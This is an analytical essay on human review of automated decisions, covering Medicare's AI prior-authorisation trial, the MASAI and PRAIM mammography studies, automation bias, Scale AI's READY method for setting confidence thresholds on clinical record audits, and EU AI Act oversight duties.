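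The companies receive a share of the savings from their reviews. Hanson's Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that they lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. This penalty may be too small to make careful review worth its cost. Suppose a company earns $200 for refusing a procedure, and a ten-minute review costs $25. If the review finds that the refusal is wrong, the company spends $25 and loses the $200. If it skips the review and 5% of wrongly refused patients appeal successfully, it loses an average of $10 per wrong refusal. These figures are invented, although 5% is the appeal rate Cigna expected for PxDx, and patients waiting for an operation may appeal more often than people disputing a bill. Medicare also ties payment to performance measures, which have to provide most of the incentive for careful review if the appeal penalty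 is too small.

Between January and March, Medicare sent letters to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained the letters through a lawsuit and published them in October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*). About 1,000 pages released earlier included reports of patient harm (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*).

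Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients described the first months of Medicare's trial as "horrendous". Federal officials say that prior authorisation can reduce fraud and contain costs. The notice announcing the trial (Federal Register, 2025) cites earlier programmes that contributed to large reductions in spending on the services they covered. Good and bad denials would both reduce spending, so lower spending can't show whether the clinicians are catching mistakes.

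### Would a minimum time help?

Using a very low average time per denial to trigger an audit would work better than setting a legal minimum. A minimum of two minutes, for example, would have ruled out PxDx's bulk signatures, but a doctor can leave a file open that long without reading it, and some denials are obvious. Cigna already tracked its doctors' speed every month, so collecting the figure should cost insurers very little.

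The audit could be small. Independent doctors could take a random sample of 400 denials and spend half an hour on each, with the full medical record. This would take 200 hours, twice as long as Cigna's doctors spent on all 300,000 denials. If the independent doctors found that 10% of the sample were wrong, the true rate would probably be between 7% and 13%.

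## Breast screening: a trial with fewer human readings

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer also decide quickly, often in about a minute, but unlike Cigna's medical directors they look at the evidence each time. In many European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), although they find cancer in only about one woman in 200. Radiologists are scarce, so it matters whether one reader would be enough.

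Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial called MASAI randomly allocated 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to a procedure in which an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram. No other case so far has tested a cut in human checking with random allocation on this scale.

### One reader or two

In standard double reading, two radiologists examine the images one after the other. At the Swedish clinic, the second can see the first's conclusion. Two radiologists discuss difficult cases at a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading.

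In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after reading the images without them. They had instructions to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the 0.7% of cases where the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the images as usual.

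This is selective review, but the score only decides whether a second person looks.

The researchers also limited the risk of the experiment. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. After 80,000 women had enrolled, the researchers checked how many cancers the AI group's readers were finding. They could have stopped the trial if the rate had dropped from the usual 5 per 1,000 women to 3, but it was 6.1. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so differences in the readers' skill are unlikely to explain the results.

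### Fewer readings, more cancers found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the readings, recalls and cancers found at screening. The final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026), adds interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years. Figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

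| | AI-supported | Standard double reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
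| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) | |

The number of readings, including those at consensus meetings, fell by 44%. Radiologists in the AI group still found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false positives.

Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because cancers that readers miss are often found between screenings, and such cancers tend to have a worse prognosis. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more of them in the AI group. The confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 18%, so the procedure narrowly passed. An 18% increase would mean only one more interval cancer per 3,200 women. The trial doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, since the difference between about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group could easily be chance.

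Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, probably overstates how well screening worked in the AI group. Random allocation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. The next screening round would presumably have found some of the extra 65 anyway, and catching them early may help. Others might never have caused harm. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the control group. None of the additional in situ cancers were of the lowest grade, the kind most likely to lead to needless treatment. The next round should show how much of the gain was early detection, because the AI group should then have fewer cancers left to find.

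### How many hours the trial saved

Lång and colleagues assumed a rate of 50 readings an hour rather than timing the radiologists. At that rate, the 48,444 saved readings amount to 969 hours, or about six months of one radiologist's working time. A programme that screens 100,000 women a year would save about 1,840 hours, roughly one full-time post.

This estimate is probably too high. The procedure mostly removed second readings of images with low scores, which radiologists may read faster than average. In the remaining readings, the radiologists also had AI scores and marks to look at.

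### Why a second reader added so little

These figures from the safety analysis of the first 80,000 women show how strongly cancers clustered by score. They cover women in the AI group who received a score.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The 7% of women with a score of 10 had 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. Within that group, the 490 women with the highest scores had 136 cancers, more than half of the total.

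If a second reader always adds about 9% to the number of cancers found, as the meta-analysis implies, most of the work in double reading goes into images where it finds very few extra cancers. A second reading of all the images with scores of 1 to 9 would have found about three more cancers, with roughly 220 hours of reading for each. A second reading of the images with a score of 10 finds about 18 more, with about three hours for each.

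The table counts only cancers that readers found, and the score is much worse at identifying those they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study of Norwegian screening data, found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. With a newer version, the first figure rose to 93.5% and the second was almost unchanged at 44.5%. Some interval cancers aren't visible on the earlier mammogram, so neither software nor a second radiologist could have caught them.

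Concentrating risk explains how the procedure could save work without detecting fewer cancers, but radiologists probably found more because the AI helped them. MASAI removed most second readings and gave the remaining readers scores and marks at the same time, so its results can't separate the effects of the two changes. A third group, with two readers and AI support for every examination, would have shown the effect of removing the second reader. Hernström and colleagues note that two earlier studies, which added AI to single reading in other ways, found only 4–5% more cancers than double reading. They suggest that different software, or access to the AI's information during the reading, may explain MASAI's larger gain.

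The radiologists also prevented many false alarms. They recalled only 39% of the women the software placed in the riskiest 1%. If they had recalled every woman with a score of 10, they would have recalled 3,800 women, rather than the 1,110 they recalled from the whole AI group.

### Germany: radiologists who chose for themselves

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The study compared examinations in which at least one of the two radiologists used AI with examinations in which neither did. Both groups kept two independent readers, so PRAIM tested AI support without reducing the number of readings.

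The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these clear, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 2.5% lower with AI, but this difference could be due to chance (−6.5% to +1.7%).

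More than half of the reported gain comes from the adjustment. The unadjusted figures are 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of only about 8%. The adjustment was needed because radiologists decided case by case whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to clear the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, which left the group without AI with more of the suspicious cases. Eisemann and colleagues tested the adjustment in several ways and it held up, but random allocation would have made it unnecessary.

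The safety net looks like a form of review that takes little time. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their decision in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. At two minutes per alert, that is about 22 minutes of reading for each cancer, although the other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the alerts that radiologists rejected.

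Radiologists read examinations with the "normal" tag faster, spending an average of 39 seconds on each, compared with 67 seconds on those without it. About 5% of the tagged examinations still went to a consensus conference, so the radiologists weren't simply approving the tag. If each reading saved in MASAI would also have taken 39 seconds, the total time saved would be about 525 hours instead of 969.

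### When the AI is wrong

Radiologists can also trust the software too much, a tendency called automation bias. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

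| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. These figures don't carry over directly to screening, where the decision is whether to recall a woman, and a rating that is off by one category may not change that decision. But they are a reason not to count a radiologist who has already seen the AI's answer as an independent check.

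In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used real AI output. Three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. The share of cancers they detected after consensus fell from 81% to 75%, while the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had previously missed.

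The software's threshold suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and using the software moved the radiologists' balance of missed cancers and false alarms closer to its own. Without it, they had been unusually suspicious, probably because they noticed how many of the images showed cancer. Sorting images by risk also produces lists with many cancers, as well as lists with almost none. A radiologist who read 5,000 images a year, all with scores of 1 to 7, would find about one cancer in that time, which makes it hard to stay alert.

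MASAI's designers meant to use this effect. They expected high scores to make radiologists look harder and low scores to make them less likely to raise false alarms. The results show no sign that this backfired. False positives stayed level, and interval cancers, which should increase if radiologists put too much trust in low scores, did not clearly rise. Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on the software could still grow over time, and 20 months is too short to rule that out.

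### Removing the last reader

Radiologists read every low-risk image in MASAI, so its figures allow only a rough estimate of what would happen if nobody did. Leaving images with scores of 1 to 7 unread in the safety analysis would have removed about two thirds of the AI group's remaining readings and missed six cancers. Radiologists spent about 100 hours on those images for each cancer they found. Leaving images with scores of 8 and 9 unread too would have missed another 30 cancers and reduced the number found to 5.2 per 1,000, about the same as standard double reading.

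Eisemann and colleagues made a similar calculation for PRAIM. If nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, radiologists would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group, but the number found would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI (4.9–29.9%). There would have been 15% fewer recalls. The 20 cancers came from 1,905 recalls, so for each cancer radiologists found in these examinations, they recalled about 94 women without cancer for further tests.

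Both estimates leave out the early warning that human readers provide when the software goes wrong. If an update or a new X-ray machine lowered the scores of real cancers, radiologists reading the low-scoring images would start finding cancers where there should be almost none. If no one read those images, the first sign might be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later.

In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports on a Spanish study in which radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. The AI had classed the rest as low risk, and nobody read them. The radiologists found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women. The net gain in cancers found is encouraging, but learning how many cancers the unread group contained requires follow-up.

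Gommers draws a narrower conclusion from MASAI. In remarks quoted by AJMC, she says the results potentially justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

### What it costs, and who is using it

The savings from fewer human readings may not cover the cost of the software. *Cost-Effectiveness and Pricing of AI Technology for Reading Mammograms*, which models screening in England, estimates that a human reading costs £4.83 and an AI reading £4.72. MASAI's procedure saved 0.92 human readings per woman, worth £4.44 at that price, but the AI had to read every examination. At these prices, the procedure costs 28 pence more per woman than it saves, so the case for it depends on the extra cancers found and the shortage of radiologists.

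Models that include treatment and later health give different results. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) simulated British screening and measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health.

| Compared with two human readers | Change in lifetime cost per woman | QALYs gained per woman |
|---|---|---|
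| AI alone | −£159.55 | 0.00009 |
| One human reader and AI | −£31.07 | 0.00019 |
| Two human readers and AI | +£72.79 | 0.00023 |

Keeping one human reader instead of none costs £128 more per woman and adds 0.0001 QALYs, or less than an hour in full health. At the model's threshold of £20,000 per QALY, that gain is worth £2. The saving from AI alone looks too large to come entirely from readers' pay, since seven rounds of screening cost only about £68 at £9.66 for two readings. Most of the saving must come from elsewhere, such as fewer follow-up tests or cheaper treatment, so it depends on how well the AI would perform with no radiologist involved.

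*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* supports keeping a human reader. AI alone missed the fewest cancers but produced 4,097 false positives and raised total costs by 1.35 million Singapore dollars. AI-assisted reading had the best economic profile. Keeping the last human reader can save enough on unnecessary tests for healthy women to cover the cost of that reader.

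In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so AI is an added expense. ISPOR's *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* summarises a model in which AI prevented 0.13 deaths per 1,000 women but cost $303,279 per quality-adjusted life year, above the usual threshold. This figure was high partly because AI found 21% more non-invasive cancers, many of which are costly to treat and would never have done harm.

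Several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark have already introduced AI, mainly because they lack staff, and randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

A Scottish evaluation shows why such programmes still need radiologists in reserve. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI helped find 11 cancers in addition to the 106 that routine screening found among 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area. But an old coding error kept the images of 4,992 other women from reaching the AI, and the software's exclusion criteria ruled out another 1,260 examinations. Human readers had to screen these women, more than a third of those eligible, without AI.

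## Clinical record audits: how much review a reliability target needs

In the MASAI breast-screening trial, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. When an AI agent states how confident it is in each answer, an organisation can use that confidence in a similar way to decide which answers a person should check. In *READY or Not* (September 2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues set out a method for calculating how much checking a given level of reliability requires, which they call READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). Most of them work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to companies that build or use AI.

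### Auditing a patient's record

They tested READY on audits of hospital records, using cases from *CliniCARE-Bench*, an earlier paper by much the same team (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). An agent receives a question about one patient, for example whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It has to find the patient's usual level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, then establish when the scan took place, which may be hours after a doctor ordered it, and check every later measurement. A rise of 0.3 mg/dL, or to 1.5 times the usual level, counts as an injury.

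The agent answers "yes", "no", "indeterminate: lack of data" or "indeterminate: medically ambiguous", and states its confidence as a percentage. The 750 cases cover 25 kinds of question, with 30 patients for each, and all come from the anonymised records of one hospital. These audits look back at care that has already happened, so a reviewer can take an hour or a day, and the limit on review is the cost of clinicians' time.

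### Choosing the cheapest policy that meets the target

READY has four steps.

1. Define success. In the main experiment, an answer is right if it matches a reference verdict.
2. Run the agent on all the cases and record each answer, its stated confidence and whether it was right.
3. Using half of the cases, choose the cheapest review policy that meets the reliability target.
4. Freeze that policy and test it on the other half, the held-out cases.

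The third step is an optimisation problem:

minimise C(π) subject to R(π) ≥ Y

Here π is the review policy, the rule that determines which answers a person checks. C(π) is the average cost per case under that policy, including the agent and the reviewers. R(π) is the share of cases in which the final answer is right, whether from the agent or a reviewer. Y is the target for that share.

In the experiment the policy is a single confidence threshold. The organisation accepts any answer at or above it, and a clinician reviews the rest. Reliability and cost are then

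R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

C = agent cost + (1 − c) × review cost

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers and h is the accuracy of the reviewers. A higher threshold means more reviews and usually a higher a. If every review costs the same, the cheapest policy is the one with the fewest reviews, so READY picks the lowest threshold that meets the target.

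A threshold that barely meets the target on one set of cases will often fail on the next, because it partly fits chance variation in the first. In the third step, Chatrath and colleagues therefore aim five percentage points above the target. In the fourth, a policy qualifies only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval reaches the target. They tried 31 targets on 16 systems, and 95% of the policies qualified with the five-point margin, compared with 46% without it.

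### An example with ten cases

Two invented agents, A and B, each answer ten questions. Both get seven right and state the same ten confidence levels, but they make their mistakes on different questions.

| Stated confidence | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 85% | 88% | 90% | 93% | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right |
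| Agent B | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right |

Suppose the target is nine right answers out of ten and reviewers correct every mistake they see. For agent A, they can meet the target by reviewing the two least confident answers. For agent B, those two contain only one mistake and the next mistake has 85% confidence, so they have to review five answers. The agents are equally accurate, but B needs two and a half times as much review.

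The difference is larger when reviewers make mistakes. If they decide each case afresh and get 90% right, A ends up with 8.8 right answers on average after two reviews, and B with only 8.5 after five. B does worse because three of its five reviewed answers were already right, and reviewers sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5

READY mainly compares OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with Anthropic's Sonnet 5, using a reliability target of 76% and assuming that reviewers are 90% accurate.

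| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review, first half | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy on the more confident half of its answers, first half | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, first half | 60% | 68% |
| Answers sent to review, held-out cases | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Reliability with review, held-out cases | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower end of the confidence interval | 79.7% | 82.6% |

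If clinicians had chosen cases at random, they would have had to review about 48% of them with either system to reach the 81% that READY aims for in the third step. Choosing by confidence saves roughly 8 reviews per 100 cases with GPT-5.4 and 19 with Sonnet 5. Neither system's confidence is an especially good guide to which cases need review, since guessing would score 50% in the third row. Each system had already answered about 55% of its reviewed cases correctly, so most reviews only confirmed right answers.

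The size of the gap is uncertain, because the figures of 60% and 68% each have a margin of error of about six points. The two systems were also nearly tied only on the first half of the cases, which Chatrath and colleagues used to choose the pair. Their breakdown by type of verdict implies that on the held-out half GPT-5.4 was right about 69% of the time and Sonnet 5 about 75%. Both thresholds were already fixed by then, so this difference in accuracy doesn't invalidate the comparison of how much review each system needed, but it helps explain why Sonnet 5 ended up more reliable.

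Sonnet 5 was also the best calibrated of the 16 systems, with an average gap of about 5 percentage points between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, compared with 15 for GPT-5.4. Well-calibrated systems often need less review, but a threshold only requires that answers given with higher confidence are more likely to be correct. If Sonnet 5 had stated 20 points less confidence on every case, it would have been badly calibrated, but READY would have set the threshold 20 points lower and sent the same cases to review. Calibration matters more to an organisation without test cases, which has to take "90% sure" at face value.

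The amount of review needed also depends on how many different confidence levels a system uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, and no threshold short of reviewing everything met the target. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate on the first half, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, but Qwen needed 62% of cases reviewed, compared with 34% for MiniMax. The lowest threshold at which Qwen met the target happened to send far more cases to review than necessary. Fourteen of the 16 systems met the target with partial review, at shares from 21% to 68%, and some of that spread comes from gaps between confidence levels.

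A target of 76% seems low for medical work, since it allows nearly one audit in four to be wrong. At 80%, Sonnet 5 needs 42% review and GPT-5.4 needs 59%. Xue, Chatrath and Zhu report in *Introducing READY*, Scale AI's launch post, that every system needs full human review at a target of about 85%. This is largely because, with the five-point margin, an 85% target becomes 90%, the accuracy they assumed for the reviewers.

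### Confident mistakes

As with robotaxis, confident mistakes go unreviewed. One patient with cirrhosis had fluid in the abdomen that nobody had tested for infection. The right verdict was therefore "lack of data", but 13 of the 16 systems gave a definite answer, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. GPT-5.4's stated confidence is generally less informative than Sonnet 5's, but on this patient GPT-5.4 stated lower confidence (78%, compared with 90% for Sonnet 5).

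On the held-out cases, the systems' "yes" verdicts were right 86% of the time, with an average confidence of 89%. Their "medically ambiguous" verdicts were right only 34% of the time, but their average confidence was still 80%.

Chatrath and colleagues also tried a rule that sends every indeterminate verdict to a person, whatever the confidence, and applies the threshold only to the rest. It needed slightly less review on average, 49% of cases compared with 53%, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. An organisation should probably use both the verdict and the confidence, and READY could test such a policy in the same way.

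Asking the agent again does not help much. In the benchmark paper, Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times each on 148 cases. In 14% to 21% of cases, depending on the system, all three runs gave the same wrong verdict.

### How accurate are the reviewers?

No clinician reviewed the escalated cases in the READY experiment. The 90% accuracy assigned to clinician review is an assumption, and it accounts for 43% of the correct answers credited to GPT-5.4 and 31% of those credited to Sonnet 5. The confidence intervals don't include uncertainty about that figure, so Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sends every case to review, has a reliability of exactly 90% with no margin of error. MASAI, by contrast, counted the cancers its radiologists found.

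In the benchmark paper, two clinicians judged the same 25 cases and agreed on 80% of them. That is compatible with 90% accuracy, because two independent reviewers who are each right 90% of the time will both be right in 81% of cases. However, the clinicians worked from reports written by AI models and did not search the records themselves.

In a larger sample, clinicians matched the reference verdict in 64 of 70 cases. The reference verdicts came from a majority vote of three AI models, two of which were also among the 16 systems being tested. Clinicians decided only the 11 cases in which all three models disagreed. In the sample, clinicians agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts but only 18 of the 24 decided two to one. In the other six, either the clinicians or the models could be wrong. Cases that an agent is unsure about probably resemble the split ones, so 90% looks optimistic for the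 cases reviewers would get.

Less accurate reviewers have to review more cases, because each review adds fewer right answers on average. If the agent is right in 55 of 100 doubtful cases, reviewers who are 90% accurate add 35 right answers, and those who are 80% accurate add 25. When reviewer accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, the share of cases that Sonnet 5 must send for review rises from 30% to 42%, and the share for GPT-5.4 rises from 39% to 69%. At 80%, nine of the 16 systems would have to send every case.

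READY also reports the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each frozen policy would still qualify: 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. This is perhaps its most useful output, because an organisation can test whether its own reviewers meet the threshold by planting cases with known answers.

The amount of review needed also depends on what counts as success. An agent can reach the right verdict by a forbidden shortcut, such as ruling out an infection that nobody tested for. If such answers count as failures, humans must review 42% of Sonnet 5's answers and 47% of GPT-5.4's, and the gap shrinks by almost half.

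Scale AI has a commercial interest in these findings. Xue and colleagues are planning READY benchmarks for other industries and inviting experts to help build them, and demand for those benchmarks depends on customers believing that ordinary accuracy scores are not enough. Xue and colleagues write in their post that "identical benchmark scores can have opposite deployment verdicts", but both systems in their example qualified. The research paper's claims are more careful, and it includes results that went against the researchers' expectations, such as the one on indeterminate verdicts. The example still supports the basic point, because the two systems had similar accuracy scores but needed different amounts of review.

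### What a review costs

The experiment reports the share of cases that people would review, but not the cost of a review. The benchmark paper gives the cost of running the agents, which is 92 cents per case for Sonnet 5 and 73 cents for GPT-5.4. If a review takes a clinician ten minutes at $150 an hour, it costs $25, and the average audit, including review, costs $8.32 with Sonnet 5 and $10.53 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 is cheaper to run, but its audits cost more in total unless a review costs less than about $2, the price of 48 seconds of a clinician's time.

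Having clinicians do every audit would cost $25 per case on the same assumptions. They would be right 90% of the time, compared with 85.6% for Sonnet 5 with partial review. Using Sonnet 5 this way saves about $17 per audit but adds 4.4 errors per 100 audits, which is a saving of about $380 per extra error. If a wrong audit costs more than that, clinicians should do them all. A fixed reliability target doesn't account for this tradeoff, because it stays the same whatever an error costs. READY allows a separate limit on severe losses, but the experiment didn't use one.

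The constant price is also doubtful, because cases that leave an agent unsure are likely to take people longer too. If they take 20 minutes each, the average audit costs $15.72 with Sonnet 5, and much of the saving disappears.

### When reviewers tire

The experiment assumes that reviewers are as accurate on their last case as on their first. If fatigue cut their average accuracy from 90% to 70%, reliability would fall from 85.6% to about 80% with Sonnet 5, and from 82.8% to 75% with GPT-5.4, which is below the target. The drop is larger with GPT-5.4 because reviewers supply more of the right answers. They would also tire sooner, since they get a third more cases than with Sonnet 5.

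Raising the threshold to make up for this could backfire, as in Turan's model of a tiring reviewer. Once reviewers' accuracy falls to about 55%, they do no better than the two agents did on the same cases. READY's equations can account for this decline if h depends on the number of cases sent, but an organisation would first have to measure how its reviewers' accuracy changes over a day.

### Will the confidence still mean anything next year?

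A policy qualifies only for one version of an agent and one population of cases. Chance alone can affect whether it qualifies. GLM-5.2, the only system that failed to qualify, was right on 75.7% of cases in the first half but only about 71% in the held-out half, although the split was random. A new model version, a change in how doctors write notes or a different mix of patients could have a larger effect. Chatrath and colleagues say that such changes require a new test, but they leave monitoring after deployment to others.

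Rerunning Sonnet 5 on all 750 cases would cost about $690, cheap enough to do after every update. It would reveal changes in the agent but not in the patients, because the test cases stay the same.

An organisation can notice changes in real use only if someone reviews some of the answers that the policy accepts. Otherwise it sees only the mistakes among doubtful cases. Sonnet 5 was right on 84% of its accepted answers, and that figure could fall to 70% before the system missed its target, provided the reviewers were still right 90% of the time. A random sample of 200 accepted answers would estimate the figure to within about five points and take 33 hours to review.

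### What companies did in 2025

Some companies already work this way. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with deployed agents and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. Some of the teams, including one that automates work on insurance claims, had an AI model score each of their agent's answers. They sent the low-scoring answers to experts and also checked a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

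Every question in the survey was optional, so its best-known figures cover fewer than its 86 systems. Of the 60 agents with an answer about steps, 68% run for at most ten before a person intervenes, and 47% run for fewer than five. Of the 31 with an answer about evaluation, 74% rely on human evaluation, but the sample is so small that the true figure could be anywhere from about 57% to 87%. The paper's abstract says that these systems "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods. Just over half used an AI model as a judge, and 39% used both. The question covered testing during development as well as checks in daily operation, so the answers don't show how many companies have a person in the loop.

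Most of the systems could wait for a person. Two thirds could take minutes or longer to respond, and about half served the company's own employees, who can often spot and correct an error themselves. The sample came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks and left out failed projects. It is also more than a year old, and agents can now work alone for much longer.

READY needs several hundred cases with known right answers, but 15 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no such set. The insurance team spent months collecting and labelling data. In daily use, the team learns of its agent's mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

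## The EU AI Act: a legal duty of oversight and what it costs

An organisation that uses READY sets its own reliability target. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems but doesn't specify how many errors the overseers must catch. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Algorithmic trading isn't among them. The European Parliament had wanted it included, but the European Commission left it out, explaining in its 2021 impact assessment that RTS 6 already regulated it extensively.

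Under the Act, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market (providers) must make oversight possible, and the organisations that use it (deployers) must find the people to do it.

### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the provider's duty. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. An overseer must be able to:

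- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output, in any particular situation
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The requirement on automation bias looks the weakest, because people can be aware of a bias and still give in to it. A warning in the manual might satisfy the wording. Naito cites research in which explanations of an AI system's output often failed to reduce the bias.

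The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

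Article 26 doesn't mention time. Cigna's medical directors had the competence and the authority to reject a denial, yet they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A European regulator who wanted to stop a similar practice would probably have to argue that the "necessary support" Article 26 requires includes enough time to read the file.

### Two people for a face match

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, the Act prohibits a deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

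If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 1%. The real figure would be higher, since a strong resemblance is likely to fool both. Requiring two confirmations also loses correct matches, 19% of them under the same assumption if each reviewer wrongly rejects 10%. The word "separately" seems to rule out the practice at the Swedish breast-screening clinic, where the second radiologist can see the first one's conclusion.

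The check also takes time. If two reviewers working in parallel need three minutes, a person walking through a station will be about 250 metres away before anyone may act. This may be one reason for the exemption, which covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the two-person check is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are probably the main users of these systems, so the Act's strictest oversight rule may not apply to most of their use.

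Article 26 keeps some protection when police use such a system to search recorded footage for a suspect. A judge or an administrative authority must normally authorise the search, at the latest within 48 hours. The police also may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the system's output.

### Approval or a stop button?

For all other high-risk systems, Article 14 allows a human on the loop, meaning a person who must be able to override any decision but doesn't have to review each one.

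Before the Act, the Commission's 2020 white paper described four kinds of oversight. A person might have to approve a decision, such as a refusal of social security benefits, before it takes effect. For other decisions, such as a refusal of a credit card, a person might be available to review them afterwards. A person might watch a driverless car and stop it when necessary, or its designers might program it to stop in poor visibility. The Act doesn't say which of these a particular use requires.

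For a system that acts in milliseconds, such as automated trading, a stop button limits damage but can't prevent the first errors. Article 14 sets no maximum response time, whereas RTS 6 requires an alert within five seconds. A provider could argue that automatic limits make up for slow human reactions, because the Act allows providers to build oversight measures into the system. Automatic limits are sensible engineering, but it is unclear how far limits that work without anyone watching count as oversight by "natural persons".

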